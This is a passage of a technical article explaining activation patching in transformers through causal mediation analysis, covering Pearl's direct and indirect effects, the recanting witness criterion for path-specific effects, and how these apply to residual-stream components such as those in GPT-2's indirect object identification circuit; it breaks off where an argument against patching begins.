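# The recanting witness problem, activation patching and path-specific effects in neural networks

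## Mediation effects and what activation patching measures

Activation patching is a technique for finding out which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input and records the activations of one part, meaning the numbers it computes. The experimenter then runs the network on a second input but replaces that part's activations with the recorded ones. If the network's answer changes, the experimenter attributes some of the behaviour to that part. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, use the technique mostly on transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

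The reasoning behind activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics for estimating how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable. A theorem in that field establishes that, for some causal paths, no standard experiment can determine how much of the effect travels along the path, because one variable, the "recanting witness", would have to behave as though the treatment were both present and absent. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) argues that the connections in a transformer guarantee such a variable for every component one might patch. Whether this is a problem depends on which quantity a patching experiment measures.

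### Causal graphs and their effects

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Each node has a structural equation, a function that computes the variable from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and from unrecorded background factors. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001, uses the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin has its own influence on the disease. With A for the treatment, M for aspirin intake and Y for recovery, the equations are

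M = f(A, U₁)  and  Y = g(A, M, U₂),

where U₁ and U₂ stand for whatever else is particular to the patient. Aspirin is a *mediator*: it lies on a path from treatment to outcome. A second path runs from the drug to recovery directly.

Let a mean giving the drug and a' withholding it. Then M(a) is the aspirin a patient takes when treated, and Y(a) is the outcome when treated. The nested expression Y(a, M(a')) is the outcome for a patient who gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as he or she would have taken without it. Pearl's three effects, for one patient, are differences between such outcomes:

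- total effect: Y(a) − Y(a')
- natural direct effect: Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')
- natural indirect effect: Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')

For the indirect effect, the patient goes without the drug but takes the dose of aspirin that the drug would have prompted.

Direct effects can be defined more simply, without the nesting, by fixing every patient's aspirin at one level and comparing treated with untreated patients. Pearl calls this the controlled direct effect. Indirect effects have no such counterpart, because holding variables constant cannot remove the treatment's direct effect on the outcome.

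One of Pearl's hypothetical cases shows how much the choice matters. A patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. If we fix aspirin at a normal dose, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect is positive. The natural direct effect is zero because it holds aspirin at its untreated level, which is none. If aspirin alone does nothing, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the treated patient recovers.

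So the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. They do in linear systems. What holds in every system is

Y(a) − Y(a') = [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')] + [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))].

The left-hand bracket is the natural direct effect. The right-hand one is another indirect effect, which keeps the patient on the drug and takes away the aspirin that the drug prompted. For the imagined patient it equals the whole recovery. A single mediator therefore has two indirect effects, depending on whether the treatment is on or off while the mediator changes. (Pearl also defined path-specific effects, which let the treatment change along chosen arrows only.)

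All of these nested quantities are hard to measure in real patients. Researchers can't observe how much aspirin a treated patient would have taken without the treatment unless they test the same patient under both conditions.

### From patients to language models

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the framework to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* and pointed out that neural networks don't have that obstacle. The prompt corresponds to the patient, an edit to the prompt to the drug, and a neuron or attention head to the aspirin. The experimenter can run the same prompt as often as needed and set any internal value by hand.

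Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They expressed the total effect as a proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, they kept the "nurse" prompt and set that neuron to its value under the "man" prompt. The effects were concentrated. On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

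Others soon adopted this framing. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used it to look for where a model recalls facts, and *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) applied it to arithmetic questions such as the product of 11 and 17. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) uses it to organise the whole field. It sorts interpretability research by the kind of mediator a study picks (neurons, directions in activation space, attention heads and so on) and equates mechanistic interpretability with extracting causal graphs from networks. *PatchLens* (November 2026), a paper on interpretability for non-experts, also introduces activation patching as an application of mediation analysis.

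The analogy is close because a network's computation graph already is a causal graph, and one whose equations are all known. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position, the *residual stream*. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. These parts are the components. Each one reads the stream, computes an output and adds it back. Leaving out the token position, Meng and colleagues' equation for layer l amounts to

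stream(l) = stream(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l).

After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model has no background factors U, so the same prompt gives the same values each time.

Later components receive only the sum. The term stream(l−1) also carries everything computed so far past the component being studied. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the stream just after an attention head as r + m, where m is the head's own output and r is the stream from below plus the outputs of the other heads in the layer. They call the routes that go around the component its *bypass*. The model's output is then a function Φ(r, m) of what the bypass carries and what the component adds.

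### Four forward passes

A patching experiment needs two prompts. The model shows the behaviour of interest on the *clean* input a, and shows it less or not at all on the *corrupted* input a'. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in", which calls for "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which calls for "Rome". For a component M there are four runs of the network, or forward passes, to consider:

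1. Y(a): run the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Y(a'): run the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
3. Y(a, M(a')): run the clean prompt, but overwrite M's output with the value saved from the corrupted run. Everything downstream of M recomputes.
4. Y(a', M(a)): run the corrupted prompt, but overwrite M's output with the value saved from the clean run.

If r and m are the clean values and r' and m' the corrupted ones, the four results are Φ(r, m), Φ(r', m'), Φ(r, m') and Φ(r', m). Two differences come out of them:

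- noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')), the loss when one component of the clean run is corrupted
- denoising effect = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), the gain when one component of the corrupted run is restored

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends reading a noising effect as evidence that the clean value is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and a denoising effect as evidence that it is sufficient to restore it. Neither implies the other, and the two effects can differ whenever a component's influence depends on what the bypass carries. Most studies patch in only one direction, which takes three passes. *PatchLens* and Zhang and Nanda describe denoising, but according to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, noising is now the default for ranking components.

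M(a) comes from a run in which everything upstream of M was clean, so denoising a late component can restore the behaviour without touching the earlier components that did much of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two to produce "Prize". Restoring the neuron is enough to bring "Prize" back, but restoring the head alone does nothing because the word "Peace" is still missing. Noising would identify both the head and the neuron as part of the circuit.

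Patching also finds only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it locates components that track the person. A component that represents "the answer should be a country" has the same activation on both prompts, so swapping it changes nothing, however much the model relies on it.

### One name for two quantities

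The phrase "natural indirect effect" appears in the literature for both of these differences.

| Quantity | Patching name | Pearl | Robins and Greenland's terms | Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | denoising effect | natural indirect effect | pure indirect effect | pure indirect effect (PIE) |
| Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | noising effect | natural indirect effect of the reverse change, with its sign flipped | total indirect effect | natural indirect effect (NIE) |

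Pearl's natural indirect effect holds the treatment at its reference value while the mediator changes, which corresponds to denoising when the corrupted prompt is the reference. Some statisticians use the same name for the effect measured with the treatment switched on. *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (2017) defines it this way, so it and the natural direct effect add up to the total effect. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) equates the natural indirect effect with the "total indirect effect" of the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland. It credits Pearl with the same definitions, although Pearl's own formula gives the pure indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also keep the treatment on, because noising is the more common experiment.

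Interpretability papers also use "indirect effect" inconsistently. Meng and colleagues use it for a denoising effect, while the survey by Mueller and colleagues defines it with a formula that has the noising form. Vig and colleagues follow Pearl, but their reference is the unedited prompt. They run that prompt and insert the value from the edited one, which counts as noising if the unedited prompt is the clean one. The inconsistency matters because the two effects can differ widely. For one attention head in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a denoising effect of 2.58 and a noising effect of 0.29. The terms "noising" and "denoising" are safer because they describe what the experimenter did.

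### The output measure, and causal tracing

Y has to be a single number. It is usually the *logit difference*, which is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer, for instance logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"). A logit is the model's raw score for a candidate next token, before conversion to probabilities. A difference of d makes the right answer e^d times as probable as the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda divide the denoising effect by Y(a) − Y(a'), so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. They prefer logit differences to probabilities partly because probabilities can miss components that make the right answer less likely.

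*Causal tracing*, the method of Meng and colleagues, is a form of denoising that corrupts the input with random noise instead of using a second prompt. The experimenter takes a factual prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", and adds Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens. The noise is scaled to three times the standard deviation of such vectors. The experimenter measures how far the probability of "Seattle" falls in this corrupted run, then repeats the run with the clean value restored at one token position and layer.

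Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) assigned to the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream only at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall the fact while the model processes the subject's name.

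The height of that peak depends a good deal on the noise. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the subject for a comparable one instead of adding noise, the effects of MLP layers no longer stood out clearly around layer 16. Across their settings, the peak under noise was two to five times as high as under token replacement. They suspect that noise produces internal states unlike those that ordinary text produces, and they recommend replacing tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda reported in 2024 that the noise variant had seen little recent use, but *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in masked tokens rather than writing from left to right. It reports how much probability each restoration recovers, as a percentage of the probability lost.

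### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence about patching comes from one small task, *indirect object identification* (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this. Over 100,000 such prompts, the logit for the correct name exceeded the logit for the other name by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

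For the corrupted prompt, Wang and colleagues kept the sentence template but used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing singles out an answer. Y is logit("Mary") − logit("John") in all four passes.

A milder corruption, used by Zhang and Nanda, changes only the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Some name still occurs twice, so a component that only signals "there is a repeated name" would carry the same value on both prompts, and patching it would have no effect. Replacing all the names reveals such components.

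Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven groups. In terms of the example prompt:

| Group | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it, "went" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", look back to "went" and send the same kind of signal, using what the previous token heads left there |
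| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last token, pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" (S is for "subject") |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do little of the copying normally, but take it over when an experimenter disables the name movers |

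The algorithm, then, is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues regard this circuit as the closest thing to ground truth for a realistic language model, largely because Wang and colleagues worked it out by hand and tested heads in groups as well as one at a time. It is still an approximation. Its 26 heads retain 87% of the model's logit difference when every other head is replaced by its average output. But a search for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently found gaps as large as 3.09, compared with the model's original logit difference of 3.56. The account also leaves out the MLP layers, and disabling every MLP after the first leaves GPT-2 small unable to do the task at all.

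## The recanting witness criterion and why it blocks identification

Natural direct and indirect effects split a treatment's influence in two, but some questions are about its effect along particular paths. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives a test on the causal graph that determines which of these path-specific effects researchers can calculate from experiments. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl call a variable that makes an effect fail this test a "recanting witness".

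### Effects along chosen arrows

Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients with pneumonia may take antibiotics, and patients with headaches may take painkillers. Every variable except headaches affects survival directly, which gives four paths from the drug to survival:

- AZT → survival
- AZT → pneumonia → survival
- AZT → pneumonia → antibiotics → survival
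- AZT → headaches → painkillers → survival

A doctor who suspects that antibiotics and AZT interact badly might ask how AZT would affect survival if the patient's antibiotics acted as they would have without AZT, while everything else responded to AZT as usual. This effect includes every path from AZT to survival except the one through antibiotics.

The general definition comes from Pearl. Let G be the whole graph and g the part of it that contains the chosen paths. As before, a is treatment and a' is no treatment, which serves as the reference. Each variable keeps its structural equation but receives its inputs in one of two ways. A parent whose arrow lies in g passes on its current value. A parent whose arrow lies outside g passes on the value it would have had under a'. If f is the original equation and u the background factors, the modified equation is

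f_g(parents in g, u) = f(parents in g, other parents at their values under a', u).

Write Y_g(a) for the outcome that these modified equations produce when the treatment is a. The path-specific effect is the total effect in the modified model, Y_g(a) − Y_g(a'). When the treatment is a', every arrow carries its reference value anyway, so Y_g(a') is just Y(a') and

path-specific effect = Y_g(a) − Y(a').

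Avin and colleagues call the arrows outside g "blocked". A blocked arrow still works, but it carries the reference value.

The path-specific effect is a natural direct effect if g contains only the arrow from AZT to survival, and a natural indirect effect if g contains everything except that arrow. For the doctor's question, g leaves out only the arrow from antibiotics to survival, and Y_g(a) is the nested outcome Y(a, M(a')) with antibiotics as the mediator M. A noising experiment on a network measures a quantity of the same form.

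### The criterion

An effect is *identifiable* if the available data determine its value, whatever the unknown parts of the causal model are. Avin and colleagues assume that the researcher has the results of every possible experiment that sets some of the variables and records the rest.

A node R, other than the treatment, is a recanting witness if all three of these hold:

1. g contains a directed path from the treatment to R.
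2. g contains a directed path from R to the outcome.
3. G contains another directed path from R to the outcome that is not in g.

If such a node exists, the path-specific effect is not identifiable.

In the question about antibiotics, pneumonia is the witness. The arrows from AZT to pneumonia and from pneumonia to survival are both chosen, but the path from pneumonia to survival through antibiotics is blocked. So we must give the patient whatever pneumonia AZT causes when we work out the direct harm to survival, and whatever pneumonia would have occurred without AZT when we work out the antibiotics. The same question about painkillers is identifiable because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so no variable has to take two values.

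The name comes from the courtroom, where a witness who recants takes back earlier testimony. Avin and colleagues write that R "tries to have it both ways". The smallest graph with a recanting witness has four nodes. The treatment points to R, and R points to the outcome both directly and through one other variable. Avin and colleagues call this graph the kite because it looks like a triangle with a tail.

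*Graphical models for mediation analysis* uses a quicker way to run the test, which is to look for a chosen path and an unchosen path that begin with the same arrow out of the treatment. Here, AZT → pneumonia → survival and AZT → pneumonia → antibiotics → survival both begin with AZT → pneumonia.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Avin and colleagues prove that a recanting witness blocks identification by constructing two causal models with the same graph and the same results in every experiment but different path-specific effects.

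They begin with a treatment A, which is 0 or 1, and a variable R that depends on A and on a hidden cause U. U is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The two models differ only in the equation for R. Writing R(0) for the value of R without treatment and R(1) for its value with treatment, the equations give:

| U | Model 1: R(0) | Model 1: R(1) | Model 2: R(0) | Model 2: R(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
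| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Model 1 the treatment changes R for everyone. In Model 2 it changes R only for individuals with U = 2.

No experiment reveals this difference. In both models, R is 1 in two thirds of cases if the experimenter withholds the treatment and in one third if the experimenter gives it. Setting R by hand doesn't help, because that overrides the only equation that differs between the models. Observing without intervening doesn't reveal the difference either. A is then a fair coin, and in both models A and R are both 0 with probability 1/6, both 1 with probability 1/6, and in each of the two mixed combinations with probability 1/3.

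The models disagree about how R(0) and R(1) go together in one individual. Counting rows of the table gives:

| R(0) and R(1) | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

To complete the kite, Avin and colleagues add a variable V that copies R, and an outcome Y. Y is 1 if V is 1, if R is 1, or if a separate fair coin U_Y comes up 1. Otherwise Y is 0. The chosen path is A → R → V → Y, and the arrow R → Y is blocked. Now set the treatment to 1, with 0 as the reference:

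1. V is on the chosen path, so it copies R(1).
2. Y also reads R directly, but through the blocked arrow, so there it receives R(0).
3. Y is therefore 0 only if R(1), R(0) and U_Y are all 0.

The coin is independent of U, so the probabilities multiply:

P(Y_g(1) = 0) = P(R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 0) × P(U_Y = 0)

- Model 1: 0 × 1/2 = 0
- Model 2: 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

Calculating the effect also requires the reference outcome, Y(0). Without treatment, V and R both equal R(0), so Y is 0 with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 in both models, and Y(0) averages 5/6. Y_g(1) averages 1 in Model 1 and 5/6 in Model 2. The average path-specific effect is therefore 1/6 in Model 1 and zero in Model 2, so a researcher with unlimited experimental data could not tell whether the path has any average effect.

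The experimental data on V and Y limit the average effect to between 0 and 1/6. Experiments show that R(0) is 0 in a third of cases and R(1) is 0 in two thirds, so both are 0 in at most a third of cases and possibly in none. The two models lie at the ends of that range.

Avin and colleagues then reduce every other graph with a witness to this one. They move the blocks as close to the treatment as possible, unblock all but one of the arrows that remain blocked, and merge the other variables until only the kite is left. They show that if the original effect were identifiable, the effect in the kite would be too.

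The proof depends on U being a background cause, which Avin and colleagues define as something a researcher can neither observe nor experiment on. If someone could hold U at 1 and run the same individual with and without treatment, R would go from 0 to 1 in Model 1 and stay at 1 in Model 2, so two runs would show which model was right. Someone who could read the equation for R wouldn't need to run anything. The theorem concerns a researcher who knows the arrows but not the equations and sees only how groups respond, which is not the position of someone with a neural network's weights.

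It also matters how the routes combine at the outcome. Avin and colleagues mention that linear models escape the problem, so that path-specific effects can be identifiable in them despite a kite. It is easy to see why. Suppose that Y = αR + βV, with V = γR. The average of Y_g(1) is then

α × average of R(0) + βγ × average of R(1).

Each average comes from its own experiment, so it doesn't matter how R(0) and R(1) are paired within an individual. The pairing does matter in the two-model example, because Y is 0 only when both routes carry a 0 in the same individual. A recanting witness therefore prevents researchers from identifying an average effect only when the routes might interact.

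### When there is no witness

Conversely, if the graph has no recanting witness and no two variables share a hidden cause, the path-specific effect is identifiable. The proof uses a rule for moving blocks. When every arrow out of a variable is blocked, the rest of the model receives only that variable's reference value, so we can block the arrows into the variable instead without changing the effect.

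For painkillers, the block starts on painkillers → survival. Painkillers have no other outgoing arrow, so the block moves up to headaches → painkillers. Headaches have no other outgoing arrow either, so it moves up again to AZT → headaches, where it stops. For antibiotics, the block moves from antibiotics → survival to pneumonia → antibiotics, but it can't move further because pneumonia also has an open arrow to survival.

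Avin and colleagues prove that, without a witness, all the blocks can reach the arrows that leave the treatment. An identifiable effect is therefore always one in which the treatment sends a along some of its own arrows and a' along the others. For painkillers, that leads to a formula with two ordinary experiments in it:

P(survival under the chosen paths) = Σ_h P(survival | set AZT to given, headaches to h) × P(headaches = h | set AZT to withheld).

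One experiment gives the patient AZT, sets their headaches and records survival. The other withholds AZT and records headaches. The results can be multiplied because the hidden causes of headaches are independent of the hidden causes of everything else. This method fails for antibiotics because the hidden causes of pneumonia affect both how many antibiotics the patient would take without AZT and how well the patient survives with AZT.

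Hidden common causes make more effects unidentifiable. Ilya Shpitser, who helped propose the original criterion, later extended it to cover them. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* explains that the extension replaces the single witness with a "district", a group of variables linked by hidden common causes. The effect is also unidentifiable if one member of a district receives the value a along a chosen path and another receives a' along an unchosen one. For example, a mediator and an outcome with an unmeasured common cause form a district.

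A recanting witness can block identification even when the question is ordinary. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* describes a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to workshops on job-search skills and sent another 552 a booklet of tips. Suppose the workshops raised people's confidence, which both helped them find work and eased depression in other ways. We want to know how much of the workshops' effect on depression came from people finding work. The natural indirect effect through work includes the path workshop → confidence → work → depression but excludes workshop → confidence → depression, so confidence is a recanting witness.

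Researchers can then ask instead about the effect through confidence and work together, or about the effect through work alone, leaving out work that people found because of greater confidence. Neither question involves a recanting witness. Researchers studying HIV treatment in Nigeria chose a narrower question of this kind because it was the one that interested them. They estimated how much of the treatment's effect on viral load ran through patients' adherence to their medication, leaving out changes in adherence caused by the drugs' toxicity.

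### The dispute over assumptions across worlds

Some statisticians object even to effects that pass the test. They call a nested outcome such as Y(a, M(a')) a *cross-world* quantity, because it takes values from two situations that can't both occur. To calculate its average, researchers normally assume that Y(a, m) is independent of M(a'), so that how patients would respond to the treatment with the mediator fixed at m is unrelated to what their mediator would have been without the treatment. The average is then

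Σ_m (average Y among treated patients with M = m) × P(M = m without treatment).

This is Pearl's *mediation formula* for a randomised treatment with no common causes of mediator and outcome. It depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose that Y and M are both 0 or 1, that half of untreated patients have M = 1, and that half of treated patients have Y = 1 whatever their M. The formula gives an average of exactly 1/2. Without the assumption, the average could be anything from 0 to 1. It would be 1 if every patient, if treated, would have Y = 1 at the mediator value they would have had without treatment.

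Pearl's structural equations imply this independence if each variable has its own separate hidden causes. The positive half of the theorem also relies on it. Other statisticians prefer weaker "single-world" models, which assume independence only among outcomes that could occur together, because an experiment could in principle test that assumption. No experiment on A, M and Y can test independence across worlds, except in the rare cases where a trial can validly give the same patient both treatments in turn.

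One defence of the stronger assumption is that it is hard to think of realistic cases where only the weaker one holds. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser reply in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) with an imagined pair of studies on river blindness, which the drug ivermectin treats. In a few patients, the drug triggers an immune reaction that damages the eye.

- People in a randomised trial (A = 1) receive ivermectin or a placebo by chance. They can also visit a clinic that treats the immune reaction.
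- People outside the trial (A = 0) decide for themselves whether to buy ivermectin from local shops. They have no clinic.

Some people are more inclined than others to accept medical care, and nobody measures this. Inside the trial, this inclination affects who uses the clinic but not who gets ivermectin, which is assigned at random. Outside the trial, it affects who takes ivermectin but has no other influence on eyesight, since there is no clinic to visit. So it is not a common cause of ivermectin use and eyesight in either group. A further experiment that randomised both trial membership and ivermectin would not reveal a problem.

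Y(1, M(0)) is the eyesight of people who have the clinic but take ivermectin only if they would have chosen it outside the trial. The inclination to accept care affects both parts of this quantity, so the independence assumption is false. The mediation formula therefore gives a wrong answer, and no experiment on the three recorded variables would reveal the error. The example is contrived, but its elements are common enough to show that the assumption must be justified in each case.

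### Splitting the treatment

The river blindness example also suggests a remedy. Joining the trial changes both how people get ivermectin and whether they have a clinic, and a researcher could change one without the other. Opening a clinic for people outside the trial would produce Y(1, M(0)) in real patients.

Robins and colleagues turn this into a general theory. They divide the treatment into parts that someone could manipulate separately, rather than imagining a mediator with a value from another world. They argue that Pearl's own examples already work this way. One, adapted from his paper, concerns smoking (A), high blood pressure (M) and heart attacks (Y). Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances in cigarettes cause them only in other ways. Let N be exposure to nicotine and O be exposure to the other substances. Current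 smokers have N = O = 1, and former smokers have N = O = 0. The cross-world outcome Y(a = 1, M(a = 0)) then equals Y(N = 0, O = 1), the outcome for someone who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes.

This outcome belongs to a single world, so predictions about it can be tested. If blood pressure and heart attacks have no unmeasured common cause, researchers can predict the outcome from existing data on smokers and quitters, again using the mediation formula. When nicotine-free cigarettes become available, they can assign people to smoke them and compare the rate of heart attacks with the predicted rate. Robins and colleagues call effects "separable" when data on the undivided treatment are enough to predict what each part would do on its own. They credit the term to earlier work by Mats Stensrud and others.

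Some trials already split a treatment like this. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* gives the example of the double-blind placebo trial, which separates a drug's chemistry from the patient's knowledge of being treated. Comparing the drug with the placebo gives a direct effect that leaves out the patient's expectations, without anyone having to measure them. The comparison goes wrong if side effects reveal who has the real drug, so some trials use placebos that imitate the side effects. It is much harder to think of one part of the job-search workshops that affects only employment and another that affects only mood.

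The two camps still disagree about when a counterfactual is well defined. Robins and colleagues require that some intervention could bring it about, and they acknowledge that Pearl may not accept this. Other statisticians avoid cross-world quantities by giving each patient a mediator value drawn at random from a group, which changes the effect they estimate.

Splitting the treatment does not get rid of the recanting witness. Its equivalent in the divided graph is a variable that both parts of the treatment affect directly. Suppose smoking also changes a variable L, perhaps how much people exercise, which affects both blood pressure and heart attacks. If only nicotine affects L, or only the other substances do, we can still use existing data to predict what nicotine-free cigarettes would do, although the two cases need different formulas. If both affect L, people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes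 will have a level of L that matches neither present smokers nor quitters, so we can't predict their heart attacks from existing data.

A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would still measure the rate directly, but it would not measure the natural direct effect under any of these three arrangements. With L in the graph, Y(a = 1, M(a = 0)) requires L to have its smoking value where it affects the heart and its non-smoking value where it affects blood pressure. No combination of nicotine and other substances produces both values in one person.

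## Which node is the recanting witness in a transformer, and whether it matters there

The residual stream of a transformer is in the same position as exercise in the smoking example. A component reads the stream, and the same stream continues past it to later layers, so the stream affects both the mediator and the outcome. A network reduced to five nodes shows which variables have to take two values when an experimenter patches a component:

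- A, the input
- R, the residual stream just below the patched component
- M, the patched component
- D, a component in a later layer
- Y, the output

A feeds R. R feeds M, D and Y. M feeds D and Y, and D feeds Y. Suppose that every node after the input holds a single number and that

M = R,  D = (R + M)²,  Y = R + M + D.

D and Y receive only sums, as in a real residual stream. Let R be 2 on the clean input and 1 on the corrupted input. Then Y = 2 + 2 + 16 = 20 on the clean run and 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 on the corrupted run.

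### Candidates for the witness

The effect through M includes every path through M, whether it then reaches the output directly or through D. R is a recanting witness because it lies on these paths and also reaches the output along the arrows R → D and R → Y, which carry reference values. M has to read R = 2 while D and Y read R = 1. Denoising produces this combination and gives an output of 1 + 2 + 9 = 12, which is 6 more than in the corrupted run. In a noising experiment, M reads the corrupted stream and the rest of the network reads the clean one, so R is again the witness.

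In the IOI circuit, if M is a name mover head, R includes the output of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Denoising M sets its output to the value it has when the S-inhibition heads process the clean prompt, while the other name movers still receive the S-inhibition heads' output from the corrupted prompt.

An experimenter might want to measure only what M adds to the output directly, without D's response to M. The only chosen path is then A → R → M → Y, and the arrow M → D carries its reference value. M now meets the definition of a witness too, because it has to be 2 as an input to Y and 1 as an input to D. The output is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, so the effect is 1 instead of 6.

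By the criterion, isolating a component's own contribution leaves R as a witness and makes M one as well. This may be surprising, because isolation seems a natural response to the worry that patching mixes a component's contribution with those of later components. The two questions coincide only for the last component in the network, which has no D after it.

D is not a recanting witness, even though patching M changes it, because D holds only one value and its only path to the output is a chosen one. When M goes from 1 to 2 in the corrupted run, D goes from 4 to 9, which is neither its clean value nor its corrupted one. This response is part of the effect through M by definition, just as the indirect effect through aspirin includes everything the aspirin then does in the patient's body. Similarly, if a backup name mover takes over when an experimenter corrupts a name mover, the noising effect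 is smaller but still well defined. D would become a witness only if the experimenter chose some of its outgoing paths and blocked others.

| | Corrupted run | Effect through M | M → Y only | Clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, as M reads it | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| R, as D and Y read it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| M, as D reads it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| M, as Y reads it | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 9 | 4 | 16 |
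| Y | 6 | 12 | 7 | 20 |

### Whether every component has a witness

According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the residual stream guarantees a recanting witness for every mediator, and their proof covers both attention heads and MLPs. An MLP's bypass is the residual stream just after the attention heads. In models that run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input, such as the Pythia family, a head's bypass also contains its layer's MLP.

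So every component has a bypass, but for a recanting witness, the bypass must also branch off at a node between the input and the component. Above the first layer, some bypass always does, because the stream entering the layer contains the outputs of earlier components, and it feeds M and also continues past M. Leaving the stream out of the graph and drawing arrows straight from each component to every later one doesn't help, because the earlier components then become the witnesses.

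Attention heads in the first layer are an exception. They read only the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token and its position. The embeddings are the input in another form, so the graph is the same as in the aspirin example. The bypass branches off at the treatment itself, which isn't a witness under the criterion.

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, describe this difference using three kinds of intervention. A *node intervention* gives a variable the same value along all its outgoing arrows. An *edge intervention* can give it different values along different outgoing arrows, and a *path intervention* can give it different values along different whole paths. They show that Pearl's independence assumption is enough to identify the result of an edge intervention, but not the result of a path intervention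 that cannot be rewritten as one. The input has its own arrow to a first-layer head, so an edge intervention on the input is enough. For a later component, the input's effects on M and on the bypass both start with the arrow A → R, so only a path intervention can separate them.

Two of the three duplicate token heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit are in the first layer. For one of these two, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a noising effect of 0.18 and a denoising effect of −0.14. This head has no recanting witness, so the difference in sign must come from the interaction between the head and its bypass.

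The first-layer exception also shows how much the criterion depends on the way the graph is drawn. If we gave the embeddings their own node between the input and the first layer, that node would technically be a recanting witness, even though the network would be the same.

The other exception is a patch of the whole state. If an experimenter replaces the residual stream between two layers at every token position, no path goes around the patch. Restoring the clean state in a corrupted run then gives Y(a), so the noising and denoising effects both equal the total effect. Replacing the stream at only one position leaves paths around the patch, because later heads can still read the other positions. Causal tracing, for instance, restores the stream at one token at a time. The stream one layer lower at the same token is then a witness, because it feeds both the restored state and the attention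 heads at later tokens.

The claim about every mediator is therefore slightly too strong, but it holds for most of the components that researchers patch.

### The argument against patching

One could try to turn this into a proof that patching fails:

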